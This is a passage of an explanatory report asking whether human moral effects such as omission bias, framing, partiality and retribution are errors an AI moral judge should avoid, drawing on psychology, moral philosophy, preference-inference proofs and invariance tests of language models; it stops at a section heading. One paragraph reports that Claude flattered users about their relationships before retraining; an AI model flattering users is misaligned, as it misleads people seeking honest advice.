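# Are human moral biases errors that an AI moral judge should avoid?

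## The question and the findings behind it

Most people condemn causing a harm more strongly than failing to prevent an equal one. They put their own relatives ahead of strangers, and many want wrongdoers to suffer even when the suffering does nobody any good. Psychologists have measured many such patterns in moral judgment and tend to call them biases, which implies that they are mistakes. Moral philosophers defend some of the same patterns as correct. The dispute now matters in practice because people ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems moral questions, and the companies that build those systems have a good deal of control over the answers. In this report, an AI judge is any AI system that a person asks for a moral verdict or moral advice, whether or not a court is involved. Today it is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, such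 as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.

Many people ask for this kind of advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled 1 million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% of those came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of the study's nine categories of request. Health, careers, relationships and money made up three-quarters of the total, but a question about how to treat a partner or a parent is often a moral question too. Some users also defer to the answers they get. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can weaken people's own judgment, describes users who repeatedly asked "am I doing the right thing" and then adopted the model's rules as their own.

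Suppose a man must decide whether his elderly mother should have an operation that might help her or kill her, and he asks a chatbot for advice. In one version, the hospital has already scheduled the operation, and he asks whether to cancel it. In the other, nothing is scheduled, and he asks whether to arrange it. Her condition, the risks and the benefits are the same in both versions, which differ only in what happens if he does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to illustrate a possible failure, in which a language model advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against arranging an unscheduled one.

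Psychologists call this pattern omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm by inaction to equal or smaller harm by action. If the tendency is a mistake, the chatbot should give the same advice both times, based on the medical facts. But according to some moral theories, people are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. On a strict version of that view, a son who arranges a fatal operation is more responsible for the death than a son who lets one proceed, so both pieces of advice could be right. Few philosophers would defend this distinction for surgery, where the risk and the benefit fall on the same patient. Philosophers defend it much more strongly when the choice is whether to harm one person to save another.

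Lee and colleagues found the pattern in all eight models they tested. On 218 paired cases, the models recommended doing nothing in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time, depending on the model. The rates for everyday questions are probably lower, because the researchers picked cases on which language models disagreed when prompted to speak for different moral theories.

### Effect, bias and principle

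Those percentages measure what the models did, and they don't show whether the models were wrong to do it. Lee and colleagues note that their measure does not imply that acting or not acting is morally better. Writers use "bias" for both the measured pattern and the judgment that it is wrong, so it helps to have separate words.

An *effect* is a measured regularity in judgment. To find one, a researcher compares the answers to two versions of a question. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses this method to score language models. In one test, the researchers ask a model what level of some resource to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. They subtract the average answer to the direct version from the average answer to the version that mentions 74%, then scale the result to lie between −1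 and 1. A score near zero means that the number made no systematic difference. Calling a shift an error requires a further judgment, in this case a safe one, that a number dropped into a question has no bearing on the right allocation.

A *bias* is an effect that is a systematic mistake by some stated standard. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* describes biases as systematic deviations from normative reasoning, meaning how people ought to reason. Applying this definition requires a norm, which logic sometimes supplies. For example, a patient who accepts a treatment with a 90% survival rate but refuses one with a 10% mortality rate contradicts himself, because the two descriptions state the same fact. This is a framing effect, a change of judgment caused by describing the same facts differently, and it counts as a bias on almost any standard.

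A *principle* is a consideration that people can defend as a reason and would keep after reflection. A mother buys her own child a winter coat when the same money, sent abroad, would do more for a stranger's child. A psychologist who measures many such choices will find an effect. Given the same measurement, someone who holds that every child's welfare should always count equally will call the effect a bias, while nearly every parent will call it a duty. An effect can also be part bias and part principle. The mother's loyalty may be sound when she buys the coat but plainly wrong when, as a manager, she hires her son over a better applicant.

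### Two families of moral theory

Much of the disagreement about which effects are mistakes follows an old dispute in philosophy between consequentialists and deontologists. *Consequentialism* is the view that the right option is the one with the best overall results. Its best-known form, *utilitarianism*, measures results by total well-being and counts everybody's well-being equally. *Deontology* is the family of views that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than their results. A deontologist may refuse to frame an innocent man even if doing so would prevent a riot that would kill several people. Other traditions include care ethics, which starts from relationships and the responsibilities that come with them, and contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

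Two imaginary cases show the difference. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, but the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people approve of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man.

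In both the switch case and the bridge case, one person dies and five are saved, so a simple consequentialist judges them the same way and regards the difference in people's reactions as a bias. A deontologist can reply that the plan on the bridge uses the man to stop the trolley and fails without him, whereas turning the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty. On this view, using a person's body this way wrongs him, and people's reactions follow a principle that they may never have put into words.

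*A moral Turing test*, an experiment in which people tried to tell human moral judgments from those of two older OpenAI models, reports that the models replicated a "moral framing effect" in dilemmas of this kind. But the footbridge and switch cases differ in their facts, not just their wording, because only the footbridge case involves a push. Calling the pattern a framing effect therefore assumes in advance that the push makes no moral difference.

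The trolley cases mainly concern the difference between harm by action and harm by omission. Psychologists have reported other effects that raise the same question, and some of these effects have far more defenders than others.

| Effect | What people do | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | Judge the same case differently when its description changes or when a different case comes before it | Almost nobody |
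| Outcome | Blame a decision more when it happens to turn out badly, though the person deciding knew no more and took no greater risk | Philosophers who accept moral luck, the idea that chance results can change how much blame someone deserves |
| Act and omission | Judge causing a harm as worse than letting an equal harm happen | Many deontologists |
| Partiality to relatives | Help their own family before strangers who need the help more | Believers in special obligations, including most care ethicists |
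| Identified victims | Give more to save one particular person than to save many who appear only as a statistic | Few defend the full effect; some contractualists defend comparing individuals' claims one by one instead of adding them up |
| Retribution | Want offenders to suffer in proportion to the wrong, even where this prevents no further crime | Retributivists, who hold that people can deserve punishment |

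### How language models come by human tendencies

A language model gets its first tendencies from people's writing. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next word better. To do this well, the model has to reproduce the habits of the text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that it will tend to replicate the habits that recur most often. If most stories treat a man who pushes someone off a bridge as a murderer, the most likely continuation of a new story about such a push will do so too, even if no developer intended it.

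A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an adviser. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or by rewarding the answers they prefer. Anthropic has described one round of this, which began when its researchers found that Claude too often told users what they wanted to hear about their relationships. They built artificial relationship cases, had Claude write two answers to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, flattered users in relationship conversations half as often as the one before it. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the whole drop, since much else changes between models. Still, the procedure shows how directly a company's own standard can shape a model's advice.

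Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more. Itzhak and colleagues took two models with different pretraining and fine-tuned each one twice, once on its own set of examples and once on the other's. They scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning examples, and the same held for versions of two further models that other people had fine-tuned.

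Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested moral questions and came to a different conclusion. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the three researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained, one was fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version had a strong omission bias and also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, a tendency human participants did not share. The other two versions showed neither bias.

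These results may be compatible. Itzhak and colleagues mostly measured general biases in small models that are now old, and they mention their own earlier work, in which fine-tuning usually strengthened biases. Pretraining may create the tendencies, and fine-tuning may then strengthen some and weaken others. For moral judgment in particular, the evidence that fine-tuning causes biases is limited because it comes from a single family of models.

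If Cheung and colleagues are right, though, developers might miss the problem because they often fine-tune models on people's ratings of the answers. Maier, one of the three researchers, told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases. In the case of the man with the sick mother, a rater who reads the advice to let the scheduled operation proceed will probably find it sensible, and so will another rater who reads the advice against arranging one, so only someone who sees both answers would notice the fault.

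### What a designer can do about them

A company that knows which human effects its model has picked up can try to reproduce them faithfully, remove them all, or keep some and remove the rest.

Reproduction is the simplest policy to carry out. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on 3,960 human decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models' choices became more like people's. They more often picked the patient who drank less, as people did, and sometimes declined to choose, which none of them had done before. They still failed to learn people's subtler preferences. Reproduction is attractive because the company seems to impose no morality of its own. But a faithful copy includes effects that almost nobody defends, so the order of the questions may still change the verdict. Somebody also has to decide whose judgments to copy. 404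 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* quotes a warning from Cheung and colleagues that the intuitions of lay people and of developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

Removing every effect would make the judge more consistent but far from neutral. Without the distinction between acting and allowing, partiality toward family and the wish to see offenders get what they deserve, the judge would have little to go on except the total of good and bad results. The company would have built something close to a utilitarian, perhaps without meaning to.

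Designers can also deliberately push a model's moral choices a long way towards one theory, at least in a small model, though some theories are harder to teach than others. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a small model that researchers rewarded for making the choices a given theory recommends. In cases unlike those it had trained on, its agreement with utilitarianism rose from about 0.21 to 0.96, where 1 is full agreement. A version trained towards deontology rose from about 0.21 to 0.66 on the matching measure before slipping back. Training towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, achieved nothing.

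The third policy keeps the effects that express principles and drops the rest. Anthropic leans this way in its constitution, which says that it wants Claude to be a wise and virtuous agent that can use judgment where people are uncertain and disagree about morality. Any company that adopts this policy has to say which effects express principles, and some are wary of that kind of authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the rules OpenAI writes for its models, argues against training them to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

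The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to the other two policies. A company that copies the public has decided that common opinion is good enough to act on, and one that removes every effect has sided with consequentialists on most of the effects in the table. A company that selects which effects to keep must at least say what it counts as a mistake, which requires a standard: a rule, theory or procedure for telling correct judgments from wrong ones.

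## Choosing the standard by which a moral judgment counts as biased

Psychologists who study mistakes about facts rarely have to argue over what counts as a mistake, because they can usually check the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments began the modern study of mental shortcuts, asked people how many words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their second-to-last letter. Most people gave a higher number for "ing", which can't be right, because every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. People seem to answer by noticing how easily examples come to mind, and "ing" words come easily. Psychologists call a shortcut like this a *heuristic*. It usually works well but goes wrong in predictable ways.

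Tversky and Kahneman could prove a factual error by counting words, but no such count can settle a moral disagreement. If one person thinks that a mother may favour her own child and another thinks that she may not, both can know all the facts and hold consistent views. In 2005 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people use heuristics in morality and law too. He thought that they learn a sound rule, such as "do not lie", and then apply it in cases where the reasons for it no longer hold. He conceded that he could not prove moral errors the way Tversky and Kahneman had proved factual ones, because it is hard to find a moral case in which the wrong answer is tempting and yet everyone agrees, on reflection, that it is wrong. More than twenty commentators replied in the same issue of the journal, and much of the argument was about what standard could be used instead.

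### The best results

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist who ran some of the early experiments on omission bias, takes his standard from utilitarianism. His best argument is that if researchers treated people's intuitions as the standard, no widely shared intuition could turn out to be wrong, and the research could not help anybody judge better. Baron therefore separates a normative model, which gives the correct judgment, from a descriptive model of how people judge and from prescriptive advice about what they should do. The normative model has to come from somewhere other than intuition. Baron and some other utilitarians think that theirs follows from a general way of analysing decisions, in which a person chooses among acts, the state of the world is uncertain, and each combination of act and state leads to an outcome that has some value. He argues that disagreement among scholars is not enough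 to refute utilitarianism, since the dissenters may not have answered the arguments for it.

Baron also has evidence that some resistance to utilitarianism comes from confusion. A given sum of money does a poor person more good than a rich one, so a utilitarian will usually want the poor person to have it. Baron and a colleague asked participants to rate how much good various things would do people, and then to judge different ways of distributing well-being itself. Participants gave less weight to extra well-being when it went to people who already had plenty, just as they had when rating ordinary goods. But those ratings already reflected the smaller benefit to people with plenty, so participants were applying the same discount twice. Baron thinks the best-known objection to utilitarianism, that it ignores how well-being is distributed, rests on this mistake.

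The experiment shows that some people are confused about well-being, but not that someone who understands the idea perfectly and still wants well-being shared more equally is confused. The argument from the analysis of decisions has a similar gap. A deontologist thinks it matters how an outcome comes about, and an analysis that attaches value only to outcomes rules this out from the start. A deontologist who refuses to frame an innocent man already knows that refusing lowers total well-being, so she won't be embarrassed to have this pointed out. As Sunstein pointed out, she can reply that utilitarianism is the heuristic, a rule that usually gives the right answer but fails in cases like hers.

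Baron can fall back on a more modest, conditional argument that if you care about results, a given tendency makes them worse. An AI judge could argue this way without taking sides. It could tell the son with the sick mother that whether the hospital has already scheduled the operation makes no difference to her survival, and leave him to decide whether anything else matters.

### A benchmark that rival theories could share

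Sunstein hoped to identify moral errors without first deciding which moral theory is true. One of his suggestions was to judge people by the theories they already hold. A utilitarian who refuses to tell a lie that would save a life has followed a useful rule of thumb where it conflicts with her own theory. A deontologist can likewise misapply his own principles. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who criticised much of the rest of Sunstein's article, accepted this suggestion. However, this method only catches errors within a theory, and moral theories disagree about most of the effects that matter for an AI judge.

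Sunstein proposed a benchmark he called weak consequentialism, which holds that the social consequences of the law are relevant, other things being equal, to what the law should be. Someone can believe this without wanting to maximise well-being, and can count the violation of a right as a bad consequence.

One of Sunstein's examples comes from experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which was almost twice as dangerous. When the researchers offered a plain choice between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, participants chose the smaller one, so they had understood the numbers. Sunstein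 argued that people apply a sensible rule, to punish betrayals of trust, to an airbag, which cannot betray anyone.

Koehler and Gershoff were not convinced that this is an error, though it looks like one that any moral theory could recognise. They replied that an airbag that kills its owner can leave the family distrusting car makers and safety agencies and feeling less secure in general, and that people may reasonably give up something to avoid that. Both sides agree that consequences matter but disagree about which ones to count, and weak consequentialism does not settle that question.

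Adler found a more general difficulty: weak consequentialism can mean two things. It may mean only that consequences count for something. Almost everyone can accept that, but Sunstein's disputed examples don't violate it, because the people he criticises can say that some other consideration outweighed the consequences. Or it may mean that consequences often outweigh other considerations. On that reading his examples are mistakes, but many deontologists will reject the benchmark. Adler himself was happy to adopt the stronger reading despite the controversy.

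Sunstein admitted in the original article that he could not demonstrate the error in some of his cases, including people's views on punishment and on acts and omissions. In his reply to the commentators, *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), he still held that people can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. He is right about effects of wording. In a well-known problem from Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same two programmes are described as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people prefer the gamble. Hardly any moral theory supports both choices. But Adler's objection applies to effects that have serious defenders.

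### Rules that people mean to follow

Some commentators doubted that heuristics were the right explanation. The psychologist Ilana Ritov (2005), in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules*, traced the choices that Sunstein criticised to two separate sources, heuristics and deontological rules. A heuristic in the strict sense works automatically, and the person using it may not know it is at work. A deontological rule may also begin as a gut reaction, but people then consciously adopt and keep it. In Ritov's example, a person with an absolute objection to destroying species may refuse to take an action that would wipe out one species but save five others, even when the results are fully spelled out. Ritov and Baron found that people with such absolute values were more reluctant to act, even though they knew that acting would have better results, on issues ranging from endangered species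 to Israel's withdrawal from occupied territory.

This makes such choices hard to explain as oversights. A person who has overlooked something should change her mind when somebody points it out, as most people do about the "ing" words, but these people had nothing left to notice. People can still follow a wrong rule deliberately, as many have with rules against marrying outside their caste. Ritov did not claim that deliberate rules are correct, only that they need a different explanation. If she is right, a critic who wants to call them mistakes has to give a moral argument, because psychological evidence alone can't show that they are wrong.

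The legal scholar John Mikhail argued in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?* (2005) that Sunstein had a theory of performance errors but no theory of moral competence. The distinction comes from linguistics. A speaker's *competence* is her knowledge of grammar, and her *performance* is what she actually says, when she may be tired or distracted. If she says "the keys to the cabinet is missing", a linguist can call it a slip because the linguist has an account of the rule she normally follows. Mikhail argued that without an account of the moral rules people normally follow, nobody can tell which of their judgments are slips.

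Mikhail's own proposal was that people unconsciously sort the parts of an action into means, ends and side effects, which would let them distinguish the footbridge and switch cases as a deontologist does. He suggested a test of this. People should accept the sentence "he threw the switch in order to turn the train" but reject "he threw the switch in order to kill the man", because the death is only a side effect. If they do sort actions this way, their different verdicts on the two cases come from a rule that is working properly. The laws of war contain a similar rule, which forbids armies to target civilians but sometimes allows attacks that will harm civilians as a side effect.

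A complete theory of moral competence would let an AI judge identify which human verdicts violated people's own underlying moral rules, but it would not show that those rules were good. That question hardly arises in grammar, because English has no standard of correctness beyond what its speakers do. Edward Stein, a philosopher and legal scholar, compared morality with humour. If human taste decides what is funny, people as a whole can't have a bad sense of humour. Similarly, if human moral capacity decided what is right, people could not make systematic moral mistakes, a conclusion that few people who have read any history will want to accept.

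### What most people think, or what experts think

The same trouble affects the simplest standard, which counts a judgment as biased when it departs from what most people think. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggested that moral truths may resemble truths about beauty or humour, which hold only because of the kinds of minds people have and the communities they grow up in. If so, wide agreement would be about the best evidence anyone could have. But a judge using this standard would, like a model trained to copy people's choices, keep nearly every effect that psychologists have found. In the disease problem, it would have to approve of two contradictory choices, since the majority makes both.

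Turning to experts avoids that result only if somebody can identify the experts. Moral philosophers cannot show that their verdicts are correct the way a chess master proves her skill by winning, and they disagree about the largest questions. In two studies that the psychologist Harold Herzog and a colleague described in their commentary, different committees that approve experiments on animals reviewed the same research proposals and reached different decisions more often than not. In one of the studies, even members of the same committee rated the proposals inconsistently. They agreed much more once they had specific guidelines, such as a detailed scale for pain. But somebody had already decided to measure pain, and guidelines can make experts consistent whether or not the guidelines are right.

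### A person's own considered view

The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann proposed that a person's moral judgment is mistaken when it depends on something she herself regards as irrelevant. This standard requires neither a moral theory nor a majority opinion. In one study they described, managers read about an employee who failed to post a package on time. Both liberal and conservative managers were harsher when the delay had serious consequences. The researchers then asked them to consider how they would have reacted had the consequences been mild. The liberals thought they had made an error and reduced the punishment, but the conservatives thought it proper to punish according to consequences. By Pizarro and Uhlmann's standard, the effect of consequences was a bias in the liberals but not in the conservatives.

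That result is attractive for an AI judge that serves people with different values, because the judge could help each of them according to their own values. But the judge could not use this standard to criticise anyone who is content with a bad view. Baron objected that showing a judgment to be a bias takes more than showing that people reject it on reflection, since some clear errors outside morality persist after much argument. People may also reflect less critically than the standard suggests. Haidt reported that he had interviewed several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos, such as safe and consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. He had never seen anyone decide that their first reaction was a mistake once the usual reasons did not apply. Instead, people looked for new reasons. More demanding methods exist, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which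 a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

An AI judge using this standard would also have to distinguish what its users really care about from what they do by mistake. Most people never write down what they care about, but they leave a long record of choices, and a company might hope that a machine could infer their values from enough of that record.

### Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

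In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what somebody wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't be done from behaviour alone when the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

Their proof uses three ideas. A *policy* specifies what the person would do in every situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person really values it. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and it covers everything about how the person acts on those values, including bad habits, biases and failures of nerve. The planner *p* and the reward function *R* together explain the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

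Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy the person follows. So every possible set of values fits everything the person does, given a suitable account of their errors. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so more data would not help. The result depends on making no assumption about how rational the person is.

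The theorem doesn't depend on silly explanations, such as a planner that ignores values altogether. An ordinary moral choice shows this. A parent can save either their own child or two strangers, and saves the child. On one account, the parent values the child's life at 3 and each stranger's life at 1, and correctly picks the larger total, 3 over 2. On another, the parent values all three lives equally, at 1 each, but reasons badly because fear triples the child's importance at the moment of choice, so the parent again compares 3 with 2.

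Observing more of the parent's choices wouldn't show which account is true, because in both accounts the parent multiplies the child's importance by 3. Both predict that the parent will save four strangers over the child, and if the danger is broken legs instead of death, or if the rescue might fail, their predictions change in the same way. The accounts differ only over whether the 3 is part of the parent's values or a mistake. If it is part of the parent's values, an AI judge meant to serve those values should say "save your child", and if it is a mistake, the judge should say "save the two strangers".

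Asking the parent would not settle the question, because what the parent says is also behaviour that the planner has to explain. A parent who says that a stranger's life matters just as much as the child's might be an impartial parent who panicked, or a partial one who has learned that this is the polite thing to say. Suppose instead that after a week of calm thought the parent gives the child a weight of only 1.5. That looks like the correction of an error, provided that calm judgments are better than hurried ones. Most people would accept that premise, and they may be right, but they did not learn it from watching the parent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, and they see their result as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

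### Simplicity and other ways out

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the shortest explanations of a person are useless. In one, the person values nothing and just happens to behave this way, and in another, the person values exactly whatever they do and never errs. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and is perfectly bad at getting it.

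They prove these points for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the useless ones. In support, they note that a sensible explanation needs a lot of detail, such as exactly how strongly each bias affects each decision, and that people differ greatly over what is rational, even when the question is about gambles and not morality.

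Later work has mostly added to the difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount the future unevenly, as people seem to, and found that such an agent's behaviour generally reveals too little about its values to identify what it ought to do. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a user with a certain kind of fixed bias can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment, no matter how long the user is observed.

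*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that applies to the parent. Suppose an adviser has only the record of choices, which is the same whether the parent is partial or panicking, and recommends saving the child with probability *q*. The adviser is right with probability *q* if the parent is partial and 1 − *q* if the parent is panicking. At least one of these probabilities is a half or less, so in at least one case the adviser does no better than a coin toss. The paper also lists things that could help distinguish the two cases, including reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified limits on which possibilities to consider. An intervention, such as changing the parent's circumstances and watching again, helps an observer who has seen only part of the parent's behaviour. It adds nothing if the observer already knows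 what the parent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose. The other two remedies need somebody to decide which statements are reliable and which limits are justified.

Looking inside the person might work better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player who calls a bet either because she wants the money or because she wants to flatter her opponent by letting him win. She acts the same way in both cases, but if she were a computer program, someone could read the code and see which she wanted. A brain scan of the parent might likewise show where the 3 comes from. But the scientist would still have to know which part of the brain stores the parent's values and which part distorts them, so the original question would remain.

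The assumptions need not be arbitrary. People often agree about one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people already share normative assumptions. People assume, for example, that a driver who misses her exit did not want to miss it. The parent's case is harder because a utilitarian and an ordinary mother do not share the relevant assumption.

Companies that train AI systems on human choices make assumptions of this kind too. A common one in this research is that people usually choose what they value most and make only random errors. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), this assumption allows an observer to estimate an agent's values with a known margin of error, although it does not describe real human limitations. But an observer who assumes that all errors are random has to interpret every systematic effect as a value.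 Such an observer would conclude that the parent loves the child more than strangers, which is probably true, but also that people in the disease problem care whether a report mentions the saved or the dead.

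## Consistency and reflection as tests for bias

Hardly anyone believes that people in the disease problem really care whether a report mentions the saved or the dead. Most of those people would be embarrassed to learn that the other wording would have changed their answer. Their embarrassment suggests that a critic can also find moral errors by comparing a person's judgments with one another instead of with a theory.

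The least demanding test is an invariance test, which checks whether a judgment stays the same when only the wording or order of the cases changes. Consistency reasoning is more demanding, because someone who judges two similar cases differently must look for a relevant difference between them and revise one of the judgments if there is none. The most demanding test is reflective endorsement, in which a person learns what caused their judgment, weighs the judgment against their other beliefs, and sees whether they still accept it.

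### Changes of wording and order

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people. Among those who read that the same programme would leave 400 people dead, only 22% preferred it. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) explain in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that if two descriptions are the same in every morally relevant way, and the two verdicts cannot both be right, the process that produced them went wrong at least once. This inference requires no moral theory. But the result does not show which verdict was the mistake, and a person who learns about it can remove the inconsistency by settling on either the certain rescue or the gamble.

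The argument depends on the two descriptions being equivalent, which the psychologist David Mandel has questioned. He suggested that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme sounds better in the first version than in the second, so people could reasonably choose it only in the first.

If training protected people from these effects, it should protect philosophers, who argue about such cases for a living. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested this twice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order of the cases swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed two comparison groups. For a larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people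 with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants read versions of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear accident. On the first problem they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were worded as deaths, and 32% when they were worded as lives saved. The figures for the other group were 83% and 43%. Mandel's reading does not explain this well, since experts presumably know that the numbers are exact and so should have shown a smaller effect.

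The same participants rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or a variant in which the man falls through a trap door, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch case averaged 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the footbridge case hardly changed with the order. Of the participants who read the footbridge case first, 45% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 24% of those who read the switch case first.

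Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but wording and order affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems did no better, nor did those who said they already had a stable opinion. However, a minute and a half with a questionnaire is far less reflection than years of thought. The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who were still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be swayed.

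McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers had described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. In experiments that gave each person only one version, the wording shifted judgments by half a standard deviation. The average person who read about lives saved leaned further towards the safe option than about 69% of those who read about deaths. However, journals prefer to publish striking results, and when McDonald and colleagues corrected for the studies missing as a result, the shift fell to 0.22 standard deviations, and the 69% to about 59%. The effect also appeared in scenarios that did not involve life and death.

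Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers behind that analysis, had argued earlier that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that he had never worked out how often framing changes people's verdicts. In one of the experiments she used to estimate this, Nick lies about a possible defect in the car he is selling. Participants read three versions, in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concluded that the order determined the answers of 22% of people and that the other 78% would have answered the same either way. Across the effects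 she collected, the stable share averaged 80%, which she thought was good enough for a belief that a person is prepared to give up if contrary evidence appears.

Her calculation is too generous, because a gap between two groups shows only the net change. A gap of 22 points could mean that 22 people in every 100 would have switched in one direction and nobody in the other, or that 34 would have switched one way and 12 the other. The share of people whose answer depended on the order could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 46%. McDonald and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tried to avoid the problem by testing the same people under both frames. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

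Demaree-Cotton makes a stronger case that framing effects undermine only some moral judgments. The experiments mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have no settled view, and research outside morality suggests that framing matters less when people feel strongly. She admits that nobody has confirmed this for everyday moral questions. Still, it would be very surprising if anyone's view on torturing a child for fun depended on what they had just read. A failed invariance test discredits only the judgment that failed it. How much instability is tolerable also depends on the stakes, and an AI judge that gave the wrong advice in one conversation out of five because of an accident of phrasing would do a lot of damage.

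### Language models and option labels

Researchers can run invariance tests more thoroughly on a language model than on a person, because the model can answer every version of a question with no memory of its earlier answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, ran such tests using dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes fail. The car will kill one of two groups, which may differ in size, age, sex and other respects. Kazuhiro Takemoto had already given such dilemmas to several models and reported that they had moral preferences, many of them similar to people's. When Oh and Demberg changed Takemoto's labels for the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2, a small model from Meta, almost always chose (B) or failed to give a valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

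They also found that a model's preference for a label could look like a moral preference, because the features in Takemoto's dilemmas were unevenly spread between the two options. In dilemmas that set pets against humans, for example, choosing Case 1 counted as a preference for the pets about three times as often as for the humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor pets over humans.

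Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and put each one to four openly available models in 16 formats, some of which differed only in punctuation. The best of the four, a much larger version of Llama, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.61% of the dilemmas. This figure makes the model look worse than it is, because 16 formats give it many chances to change its answer, and the researchers had set the models to answer with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed even if the question had not. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. The large Llama was fairly consistent when the groups differed only in number, or when one group was human and the other was not. It was least consistent when they differed only in sex, which most people think should make no difference. A judge forced to choose between a man and a woman might reasonably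 toss a coin, and would then fail the test without having made a mistake.

Otherwise, the test is a good first filter for developers. A model that prefers (B), or that leans towards "no" as the chatbot in Cheung and colleagues' study did, may seem to have a view about whose life matters more. Developers can sensibly ask whether that view is a bias or a principle only after checking that it exists.

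### Comparing similar cases

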